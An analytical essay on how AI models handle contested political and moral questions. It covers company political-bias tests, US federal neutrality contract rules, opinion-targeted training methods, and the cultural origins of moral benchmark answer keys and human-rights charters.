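On contested political questions, the two companies mostly aim to present several views. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political stance, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing political questions without a valid reason.

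The test has about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, worded from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than its earlier ones. The models gave more biased answers to charged liberal prompts than to charged conservative ones. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero.

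OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses to real users, including recipes and computer code, show any sign of political bias. If one response in a thousand were about politics, almost a tenth of the political responses could be biased under that estimate.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics. The requests in each pair take opposing sides of the same topic, such as the Democratic and Republican positions on health care. A model is even-handed on a pair if it gives both requests similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

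A model can score high by helping either side about equally, even if its individual answers are not balanced. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. The standard can also conflict with accuracy. If one side's position depends on a false claim, a model would have to invent evidence to support both sides equally well.

Each company tested its own models and used its own model as the grader. Anthropic checked a sample with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude's verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. This agreement doesn't rule out bias, since two graders with the same lean would also agree. The comparison between companies is also rough, because Claude ran with Anthropic's standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such instructions.

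Both tests also center on American politics. OpenAI took topics from the main US parties' platforms, added cultural subjects such as parenting, and tested in American English first. It says early results suggest the same kinds of bias appear in other regions. Anthropic says it did not assess politics in other countries. A model could do well on both tests and still treat as settled any view the two American parties share, such as that an adult daughter has the right to refuse a marriage her father has arranged.

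Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, independently tested several models for The Washington Post with questions modelled on those in the user-ratings study by Stanford and Dartmouth researchers. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. The ChatGPT result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own scores, because OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as bias. However, the Post ran its test eight months after OpenAI's and used different questions.

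### What adapting to the user does in practice

OpenAI also lets users adjust how ChatGPT talks to them. OpenAI says in *Intellectual freedom by design* that these settings change how the model communicates facts but not the facts themselves. ChatGPT can also use what it remembers from a user's earlier conversations.

Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested the effect of this memory just before the American midterm elections (CITP Blog, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). In five states with close Senate races, 160 users put the same questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two other models, not told the memory setting, rated each answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans). Repeating the questions let the researchers separate the effect of memory from ChatGPT's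 ordinary variation between runs.

Turning memory on moved answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a small shift. Törnberg and Schimmel saw much larger shifts when a single sentence stated the user's politics, so what a user says in the prompt appears to matter far more than what ChatGPT remembers. Memory's effect came from what the answers emphasized, and only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright.

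A week after the election, the researchers repeated the experiment with 167 users, asking ChatGPT whom they should have voted for given a stated priority such as the cost of childcare. *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports that ChatGPT named a candidate as the better match in 34 of 616 answers, mostly a Democrat. Before the election, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice had cited an official voting-information service that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. ChatGPT's earlier reticence may therefore have depended partly on a measure for the election period. The researchers call both sets of results preliminary.

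### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

The US government requires the models it buys to be neutral. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, sets two "Unbiased AI Principles". *Truth-seeking* requires models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* requires them not to distort answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can therefore comply by disclosing a model's slant, for example by publishing its standing instructions.

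Some of the order's complaints are about accuracy. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of Vikings and America's founders in pictures, which is an error whatever one thinks of DEI. But its definition of DEI also covers the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers study whether unconscious bias affects hiring, and people on opposing political sides disagree about it, so a rule that classes the concept itself as dogma is not neutral.

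The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for federal agencies. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until March 2026 to update their policies so that language model contracts would include the principles, and the instructions expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a usage policy and a technical summary of the model, and may ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, but OMB set no test or pass mark. A company could submit results from the kind of test that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) criticizes this reliance on self-evaluation.

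Agencies have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, put its contract clause into effect on 19 October 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause drops a draft's ban on partisan judgments and asks only for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that this phrase could mean very different things to different people (quoted in Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

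The Pentagon kept the original principles. A memo dated 20 October makes compliance mandatory and supplies sample contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a notice that an output may break the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The order therefore remains in force, but agencies apply it through different contract terms and without a common measure of neutrality.

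The US government's own chatbot shows how truth-seeking and neutrality can conflict. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the America.gov chatbot, launched on 29 September, at first contradicted Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. It then stopped answering certain political questions, including ones about past elections, but still corrected some of his other claims. Truth-seeking favours the first answer, and declining to answer is neutral between Trump and his opponents only if the election result is a matter of opinion.

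### Training towards a chosen spread of opinion

Instructions and contract terms mostly govern how a model talks about contested subjects, but some researchers have tried to change the underlying preferences. Mazeika and colleagues, who had found a left-wing lean in their models' fitted utilities, trained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. In a real assembly, members of the public chosen by lot discuss an issue and make recommendations. The simulation used profiles of citizens drawn from US census data.

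The retrained model showed less political bias, and the change carried over to scenarios outside its training. Developers can therefore alter these preferences, but the new ones came from a simulated assembly, in which a language model estimated what people in one country, the United States, would choose. Models make systematic errors when they estimate a population's opinions, and the assembly could pass those errors on to the retrained model.

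The training method that Dierking and colleagues propose lets a developer choose the target directly. It adds a second penalty to ordinary preference optimization, for departing from a chosen distribution of perspectives *q*. When this constraint changes the outcome, the share *p* of answers expressing perspective *s* is

$$p(s)\propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}$$

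Here *p*_RLHF is the share that ordinary optimization would produce, and *β* is larger when the developer optimizes harder for reward. A smaller *η* makes the new penalty stronger. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add to 1.

In the earlier example, where a woman and her parents disagree about whom she should marry, a reward gap of 0.1 and a *β* of 50 turn an even split into 99% for her side. If the developer sets *q* to 50–50 and *η* to 50, her side's share is 92%. With an *η* of 5, it is 61% and can't go above about 62%, however large *β* becomes. The method changes only how often each perspective appears, so the best-rewarded arguments for the parents' side remain the most likely ones on that side.

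One language model decides which prompts raise the chosen issue, and another places each answer on a scale between the two sides. Training compares the target with the answers to all the relevant prompts together, so the model doesn't have to vary its answers to a single user. Dierking and colleagues have tested this in only two settings, both with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In each, training pushed the model towards one side of one cultural dimension while its answers on a second dimension moved closer to the target. They leave open how a developer should choose that target.

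Preferences collected in several countries could help. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the five-country study that found wide variation in every country, also introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of nearly 200,000 comparisons between answers. The study found that the usual way of collecting such data hides disagreement, because developers typically ask people to choose among several answers sampled from one model, and those answers tend to express the same values. A rater who sides with the father can't show it if every answer supports the daughter. When the researchers had the model write contrasting answers, training methods learned people's varied preferences better.

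### Whether neutrality is itself a liberal value

Anthropic wants its models to be even-handed because it believes that a model that unfairly favours certain views fails to respect users' independence and to help them form their own judgments. This reason is liberal in the sense that it rests on a commitment to individual autonomy. Someone who believes that elders or clergy should settle moral questions need not accept it. To such a person, a model that sets out several views of filial duty and leaves a 22-year-old to choose favours her judgment over her parents'.

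The best reply is that people can want neutrality without valuing autonomy. A devout Jordanian and a secular Swede who use the same model can't both have their own values as its default, and neither controls the company that trains it. Each may prefer a neutral model to the risk of one that favors the other's values. OpenAI also gives a practical reason, that people can use ChatGPT to learn only if they trust it to be objective. Stanford GSB reports that more users trust models prompted to be more neutral, though the users in that study were all American.

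Illiberal societies have also made room for conflicting values. The Ottoman Empire let Christian and Jewish communities run their own family law under their religious leaders, although Muslims had a higher status. That arrangement protected communities from one another but did little for a member who disagreed with her own leaders. A model built this way would adapt to the user's community and tell the daughter what the community's elders expect of her.

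The practical argument is therefore strongest between groups that have to share a model. It is weaker where one side doesn't need to compromise, as when a government can require every public chatbot to uphold its official values. It also doesn't settle disputes within a group. A father may accept a model that is neutral between Jordan and Sweden but object to one that is neutral between him and his daughter. A developer that chooses to have the model advise her as an individual, rather than as a member of her father's household, is making a liberal choice that the compromise between Jordanians and Swedes does not justify.

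## Whose judgments count as the right answers

Neutrality suits questions on which reasonable people disagree. Most tests of moral judgment instead assume that each question has a right answer, and researchers mark a model's replies against a key. Scores on these tests tend to rise with model size, and some people take the rise as evidence that capability improves values. That inference needs five premises:

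1. Larger models score higher on moral tests.
2. They score higher because their moral judgments have changed, and not just because they read the questions better or answer more consistently.
3. The answers in the key are right, and not merely the opinion of the population that supplied them.
4. The improvement comes from greater capability, and not from extra training towards the answers in the key.
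5. The judgments a model gives on a test also guide what it does elsewhere.

Larger models generally match human moral judgments better. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced ETHICS, a test with more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. GPT-3's average score on this test rose slowly across four versions as its size increased from 2.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. Takemoto fitted his scaling law to 75 model configurations of 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, and found that the distance from human preferences was about 21% shorter for each tenfold increase in size. However, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found no remarkable difference by size when it compared models with global survey data, though the models included the very old GPT-2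 Large.

Better reading comprehension explains some of the gains. Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) list sentences that GPT-4o misjudged in *JETHICS*, a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS. One described shopping in midsummer without leaving any child in the car. GPT-4o marked it as unacceptable, probably because it missed the "without". A model that reads the sentence correctly will score higher even if its views about leaving children in hot cars are the same. Greater consistency can similarly change results on the Moral Machine, where a model that answers erratically shows weak preferences about everything. Takemoto leaves open whether larger models are converging on a shared moral outlook or only becoming more consistent.

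The fifth premise is weak, since Jung and colleagues found that scores on moral questionnaires did not predict the advice models gave. Researchers rarely examine the premise about the answer key. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports that 79% of the alignment papers it sampled neither defined nor described what they meant by "values", although 90% treated values as measurable.

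### Who wrote the keys

English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote and labelled the ETHICS examples. Most worked through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Several workers relabelled each example, and the researchers threw out examples with low agreement. The longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and the researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. For the questions about well-being, workers ranked events from the perspective of "a typical person from the US". Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and they warn against using the dataset for questions on which people significantly disagree.

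This rule removes questions the labellers disagree about, but it keeps questions where they agree with each other and people elsewhere do not. American workers disagree about capital punishment, so an example about it would drop out. Nearly all of them would probably say it is wrong for a father to forbid his adult daughter to take a job, so that example would stay in the test with "wrong" as the answer, even if most people in some other country disagreed.

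Hendrycks and colleagues checked for such differences by having ten Mechanical Turk workers in India relabel each short commonsense example in the test set. The workers' majority vote matched the key 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspect that idioms and misunderstandings explain many of the mismatches, and their random tie-breaking must explain some. American and Indian workers therefore largely agree on these examples. But English-speaking Indians who take jobs on an American website may be closer to American opinion than other Indians are, and nobody repeated the check on the other parts of the test.

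ETHICS also became part of the training data for Delphi, a model that judges everyday actions. For example, Delphi calls "helping a friend" good and "helping a friend spread fake news" bad. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) combined 1.7 million judgments from existing datasets. They kept the judgments unchanged, so the agreement rule behind each one depends on its source dataset. On judgments not seen in training, Delphi matched the answer key 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3.

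*Social Chemistry 101* (2020), another of the five datasets in Delphi's training data, reports that 89% of its 137 annotators identified as white and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. According to *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), the situations they judged came from sources such as the American advice column Dear Abby and two Reddit forums. American life therefore shaped the choice of situations as well as the judgments. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that the Delphi team called its project diverse without giving evidence that the annotators differed in age, gender or background.

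Delphi's judgments resemble those of its annotators. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave it standard psychological questionnaires after predicting that it would answer like young, English-speaking North Americans. Delphi ranked personal autonomy above religious and communal duties, and care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty. Younger Americans tend to have similar priorities. The comparison is rough, because Delphi agreed with nearly every statement, and the researchers had to measure how consistently it rejected mildly opposed versions of the statements.

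Some answer keys draw on more countries. The Moral Machine collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories, and Takemoto measured how far each model was from the average of all those decisions. That average may not describe any population. If people in one country strongly prefer to save the young and people in another hardly care about age, the average is a moderate preference that is typical of neither country. The participants were also volunteers who found the website, so they were not a representative sample of any country.

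*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) introduced UniMoral, a dataset of 5,256 instances in six languages. Three annotators reviewed each scenario and filled in questionnaires on their own moral and cultural values, so researchers can see what kind of person gave each judgment. The annotators' ethical preferences varied with their first language. Still, three people are too few to represent the speakers of a language. If 40% of a population holds a view, the majority of a random group of three will hold it about 35% of the time, and the answer key will then record a minority opinion.

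### Scores in other regions

Few of these tests report scores by region. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that a global average can hide local gaps of up to 21 points. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, found that models' verdicts changed with the language, but their underlying reasoning changed much less. That reasoning was mainly utilitarian, or concerned with consequences for overall welfare, in five of six languages. The values that models associated with each language only occasionally matched those of its speakers.

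JETHICS is the closest comparison to ETHICS, because Takeshita and Rzepka followed the same method with about 78,000 Japanese examples. Three or four crowdworkers checked each label, and the researchers dropped examples with split votes. The table shows scores from 0 to 1, including averages calculated from the published category scores.

| Model | Average of all categories | Commonsense morality |
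|---|---|---|
| llm-jp, 3.7 billion parameters | 0.326 | 0.823 |
| llm-jp, 13 billion parameters | 0.497 | 0.890 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.367 | 0.804 |
| Llama 3 8B with further Japanese training | 0.479 | 0.872 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.508 | 0.914 |
| GPT-4o | 0.713 | 0.943 |

Some of GPT-4o's errors seem to come from missing information about Japanese customs. For example, it classified singing a children's cartoon theme song at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony as acceptable. But it matched the Japanese key on 94% of the commonsense examples. Takeshita and Rzepka add that a label does not show that an action is morally right, since only a few people judged each example.

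### One key and two populations

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions. Populations A and B agree on 80 of them and give opposite answers to the other 20, and the answer key uses A's answers. A small model scores 70% and a larger one scores 95%.

The disputed questions can account for at most 20 of the 25 extra points, and only if the small model gave B's answer to all of them and the larger one gave A's. A small model is more likely to guess, and would then give A's answer to about 10 of them. The larger model can earn at most 80 points on the shared questions, so it must have given A's answer to at least 15 of the disputed ones. In that case, the disputed questions account for 5 to 10 of the 25 points.

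To find the exact number, a researcher can mark the same replies against B's key as well. If *d* is the number of disputed questions that a model answers A's way, and *S*_A and *S*_B are its scores on the two keys, then

$$d=\frac{S_A-S_B+20}{2}$$

The formula works because the shared questions add the same amount to both scores.

| Model | Score on A's key | Score on B's key | Disputed questions answered A's way |
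|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| Larger model that always sides with A | 95 | 75 | 20 |
| Larger model that gets every shared question right | 95 | 85 | 15 |

The second key separates the opinions A shares with B from those it doesn't, but it can't show how the model arrived at its answers. A model trained only on A's writing would learn A's answers to all 100 questions, including the 80 that B also accepts, so all 25 points could come from copying A. Whether B's agreement makes those 80 answers more likely to be true is a separate question.

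A model may side with A on a disputed question because A is right, rather than because it is copying A. Suppose both populations are right about the 80 questions they agree on, A is right about 12 of the other 20, and B is right about the remaining 8. A model with perfect moral judgment would then score 92 on A's key. The larger model scored 95, so it must have given A's wrong answer to at least three questions. Each point above 92 requires another wrong answer, so higher scores in that range indicate worse judgment.

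The Indian relabelling allows a rough version of this calculation for ETHICS. On the commonsense part, GPT-3 scored 73.3% and RoBERTa-large scored 90.4%. The Indian majority disagreed with the answer key on about 6% of the short examples. If the long Reddit stories divide opinion no more than that, at most about 6 points of the 17-point gap between the models can come from examples on which the two groups of workers disagree.

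### Three explanations for a rising score

A larger model may score higher because it has better moral insight, because it knows more about what the testers think, or because its developers trained it more towards the testers' norms. Each explanation predicts something researchers could observe.

If training is responsible, scores should jump after a model learns from the testers' judgments, even if the model is no larger. Researchers have seen this several times. Delphi, with 11 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by more than 32 points. RoBERTa-large, also much smaller than GPT-3, outscored it on ETHICS after training on thousands of the test's examples, while GPT-3 saw only a few dozen in its prompt. Llama 3 8B gained 0.112 on JETHICS after further training in Japanese, though some of that gain probably came from reading Japanese better.

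These results show that training can raise a score without a larger model, but not that training caused the rise among commercial models. Takemoto mostly used post-trained models, so his law combines the effects of size and post-training. Adding the release date did not improve his predictions, which is some evidence against newer training methods explaining the trend. But 95% of his models came out in 2024 or 2025, too short a period to settle the matter.

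If a model has learned its testers' opinions, it should be good at predicting what a named group thinks, and its answers should shift when the person asking appears to change. Törnberg and Schimmel found such a shift on American politics when they introduced the person asking as a Republican. The models Mohammadi and colleagues tested predicted moral opinion well, especially in the West. Some of the ETHICS questions even require a model to predict opinion, since GPT-3 was prompted to judge whether "most people" would believe a statement reasonable. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly describe ETHICS as a test of moral knowledge. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzin and other researchers use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without understanding it.

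Some results don't fit the idea that models only report majority opinion. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared models with a nationally representative sample of people on concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, and found that the differences grew with capability. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), most models strongly rejected harming one person for the greater good and strongly endorsed equal concern for everyone's welfare. These views matched neither those of ordinary people nor any moral theory, although larger models were closer to ordinary people. A model that moves away from the majority may have better insight, or it may be moving towards the views of a smaller group, such as its raters.

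If larger models also score higher against another population's answers, that would suggest their gains come from moral insight rather than knowledge of the original testers' views. On the Japanese benchmark JETHICS, the larger llm-jp model beat the smaller one by 0.171, and GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 0.205. But larger models may also have learned more about Japanese opinion, and Japan is one of the countries whose survey answers models already match well. The comparison would be stronger evidence if researchers gave both populations the same questions and separately reported models' scores on those where the populations disagreed, but none of these studies did.

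A correct verdict that contradicts the testers' majority would be the best evidence of insight, but these tests count every such verdict as an error. Takemoto found that models that reason at length before answering were closer to the human average, especially among smaller models. This could mean that reasoning improves moral judgment, but his measure would have penalized a model that reasoned its way to a better answer than the average person's. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, argue that reasonable moral disagreement rules out a definitive "ground truth", and that researchers should assess the quality of a model's reasoning instead.

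A researcher would then need a way to identify correct verdicts without counting votes. One option is to use human rights charters, as Zhou and colleagues did to judge models' survey answers. Another is to look for cases in which the majority relied on a factual mistake or later changed its mind. For example, a researcher could train models of increasing size only on text written before the 1780s and see whether the larger ones condemned slavery more often, contrary to most of their training text. None of the studies described here has run such a test.

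## Human rights as a standard above any one culture

Human rights charters could provide a standard for judging models' answers that doesn't come from one country's crowdworkers. In 1948 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose 30 articles cover matters including torture, fair trials, religion, marriage, work and education. Groups of states in Africa, the Arab world and South-East Asia later agreed on regional charters. A critic of a model's answer could point out that it conflicts with all of these documents, rather than appeal to one country's opinions. If the models' Western-looking answers also turned out to be the ones that respect the charters, their resemblance to Western populations would be a weaker reason to distrust them.

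Zhou and colleagues tested this idea in the study that compared GPT-3.5's answer on wife-beating with those of New Zealanders and Tajiks. They asked whether models whose answers are less similar to those from WEIRD countries also give more answers that conflict with human rights.

### Five models, three assessors and four charters

They put questions from the World Values Survey's seventh wave to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, Qwen and BLOOM, a 2022 model that an international research project trained on text in 46 languages. To measure how WEIRD a model was, they ranked the countries by how closely people's answers matched the model's. They then ranked the same countries by each WEIRD trait, using, for example, the political rights score from the American organization Freedom House to rank them by democracy. Kendall's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. Leaving ties aside, it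 is

$$\tau=\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

*P* is the number of country pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. Four countries make six pairs, so if the rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, τ is 4/6, or 0.67. GPT-3.5's correlation with the democracy ranking was 0.42, so the more democratic country was closer to the model in roughly 71% of pairs. For BLOOM and Qwen the correlation was 0.30, or about 65% of pairs. All five models leaned towards WEIRD countries, and BLOOM and Qwen were "less WEIRD" only in that they leaned less.

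GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM then assessed the answers. Each read an answer alongside a charter and judged, article by article, whether the answer violated it. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three assessors classified it as one. Each tested model's score was the percentage of its answers that violated at least one article. Zhou and colleagues did this for the Universal Declaration and three regional documents: the Human Rights Declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab Charter on Human Rights, and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights.

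To check the assessors, two of the researchers labelled 150 answers by hand. They agreed on 88%, and an expert on the Declaration helped settle the rest. The assessors matched the final labels 91% of the time.

That figure is limited evidence that the assessors are reliable, because they flagged only 12% to 16% of answers under the Universal Declaration. If about 14% of the 150 answers were violations, an assessor that never flagged anything would have been right about 86% of the time. The assessors also got most of the disputed cases wrong. These mainly concerned gender equality and discrimination, such as whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights. Cultures disagree on many of the same subjects, so the assessors were least reliable on the subjects that matter most for comparing models.

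### Did the less WEIRD models do worse?

According to the abstracts of both versions of the paper by Zhou and colleagues, models with less WEIRD values, such as BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. The table shows the violation rates and each model's WEIRD score, which is the average of its five rank correlations.

| Model | WEIRD score | Universal Declaration | ASEAN | Arab Charter | African Charter |
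|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.24 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Under the Universal Declaration, Qwen is 2.1 points worse than GPT-4 and BLOOM is 3.7 points worse, so the "2% to 4%" seems to be the gap to GPT-4 in percentage points. Qwen is level with GPT-3.5, which Zhou and colleagues call the most WEIRD model, and does better than Llama-3. Under the ASEAN declaration, GPT-3.5 has the highest rate, and BLOOM does better than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters. Only GPT-4 has the same rank, first, in every column.

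Zhou and colleagues mark Llama-3 as the worst model in the ASEAN column, at 15.8%, although GPT-3.5's figure is 16.7%. Their text also describes Llama-3 as the worst under all three regional charters. Either the marking is wrong or one of the two figures is a misprint. Even if GPT-3.5's figure is too high, Llama-3's is still well above those of both less WEIRD models in that column.

The differences are also small in absolute terms. The violation rates for individual themes rise in steps of about 0.3 percentage points, which suggests that each model gave around 350 answers. If so, Qwen gave about seven more violating answers than GPT-4, and BLOOM about thirteen more. If the answers were independent, two equally good models would typically differ by about 2.5 points by chance. A paired test could detect smaller differences because the models answered the same questions, but Zhou and colleagues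 do not report one for the violation rates.

BLOOM's result could also reflect that it is an older, weaker model. A model that misreads questions or picks points on a scale at random will give some answers that look like violations. BLOOM and Qwen answered "somewhat" when asked whether stealing property can be justified, which the assessors counted as a violation of the right to own property. Nine of the ten points on the survey's scale mean that stealing is at least slightly justifiable, so a model choosing at random would usually fail this question whatever culture it resembled.

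GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from the same company and have nearly the same WEIRD score, but GPT-4's violation rate is 2.0 to 3.2 points lower under every charter. Something other than resemblance to the West must explain that gap, possibly GPT-4's greater capability or different post-training. GPT-4 also judged its own answers, as did Qwen and BLOOM, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 did not judge theirs.

The abstract's two examples don't support a link with less WEIRD values either. BLOOM agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is, but so did GPT-3.5. It also agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man, as did Llama-3.

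Some of the flagged answers don't endorse a violation. The survey asks how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in elections. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the assessors treated this as a violation of the right to take part in government. A Pakistani who gives that answer is reporting an abuse. Llama-3 agreed that the only acceptable religion is one's own, and the assessors treated this as a violation of freedom of religion. But Article 18 of the Declaration protects people who hold that belief.

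Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that many survey questions have little to do with rights, and propose a shorter set for future work. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, argue for evaluating models in the settings where people use them, with political journalism as their case study. This approach would avoid treating a survey answer as if it had harmed someone.

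### When rights compete

In most real disputes about rights, a right conflicts with another concern, such as public safety. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, wrote 144 scenarios with the help of GPT-4.1. In each one, a government restricts a right from one of 24 articles of the Universal Declaration. The restriction is minor or severe, and the setting is ordinary life, civil unrest or a natural disaster. They translated the scenarios into seven other languages and gave them to eleven models. GPT-4.1 then graded the free-text replies from 1 (strongly rejecting the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorsing it).

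The models accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. GPT-3.5's average grade was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi, so a Hindi speaker who asks about a curfew may get a reply that defends it more strongly than the reply a Spanish speaker would get. The grading is fairly imprecise. Two human evaluators gave the same grade to only 56% of a sample of replies, though their grades were within one point on 95%. That imprecision alone cannot explain a difference of nearly two points.

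Every model was also more willing to limit economic, social and cultural rights, such as the right to education, than civil and political rights, such as the presumption of innocence. The Declaration does not rank these rights, but the preference matches the position of the United States, which has ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights but not the one on economic and social rights. If the models learned this ranking from American text, they are departing from the Declaration in a Western direction, so agreeing with the Declaration is not the same as agreeing with the West.

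The pattern may also have a less cultural explanation. International law lets states suspend some rights in an emergency but never the ban on torture, and freedom from torture was among the rights the models protected most. It is also easier to defend closing schools after an earthquake than torturing someone. The models also readily accepted limits on property and freedom of movement, which the study counts as civil rights, so the two groups of rights were not clearly divided.

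Samway and colleagues found that instructions changed the results greatly. When they told models to defend either individual rights or government authority, the scores in English differed by an average of 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B, which scored 2.27 with no instruction, endorsed nearly every restriction when told to defend the government. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction. Anthropic took some of the principles in an early version of Claude's constitution from the Universal Declaration, which may explain part of that resistance. It also means that a good score against the Declaration can result from training towards it.

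### Who wrote the Universal Declaration

A charter can only be a standard for all cultures if it reflects the values of more than one. While the United Nations was still drafting the Declaration, the American anthropologist Melville Herskovits doubted that such a charter was possible. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had asked scholars around the world for their views on human rights, and Herskovits published his reply in the journal *American Anthropologist* in December 1947. According to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*, he argued that "universal human rights" encoded Euro-American ideas of the individual and private property and would end up serving imperialist aims. He wrote in a personal capacity, but people later took his reply for something like the Association's official position.

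The worry about empire was reasonable. European states still ruled most of Africa and much of Asia, and the United Nations had only four African members, including South Africa, which was about to introduce apartheid.

The drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was less purely Western than its critics suggest. Eleanor Roosevelt chaired the UN commission that wrote it, and the vice-chairman was Peng Chun Chang, a Chinese philosopher and playwright. Chang drew on Confucian thought and opposed basing rights on God or nature, so that people of any religion or none could accept them. As a result, Article 1 says that human beings are endowed with reason and conscience but does not say by whom or what. Hansa Mehta, an Indian campaigner for women's rights, objected to the wording "all men", and the article now begins with "all human beings". Charles Malik, a Lebanese philosopher, defended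 the rights of the individual against the state and the group, including the right to change one's religion.

These three were not typical of their countries. Chang had a doctorate from Columbia, Malik had one from Harvard, and Mehta had studied in England. John Humphrey, a Canadian, wrote the first full draft, borrowing from several existing texts. One was the American Law Institute's *Statement of Essential Human Rights* (1945), whose title page credits a committee "representing principal cultures of the world". The Institute, an organization of American lawyers, had appointed that committee, so it had decided which cultures were the principal ones and who would speak for them.

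Forty-eight countries voted for the Declaration in December 1948, none voted against, and eight abstained. Zhou and colleagues say 58 nations supported it, but that was the UN's entire membership at the time. The governments of Muslim countries disagreed with one another, as well as with some Western governments. Saudi Arabia abstained, partly because of the articles on marriage and on changing one's religion. Pakistan, whose foreign minister cited the Quran in defence of the right to change religion, voted in favour, as did Egypt, Iraq and Syria.

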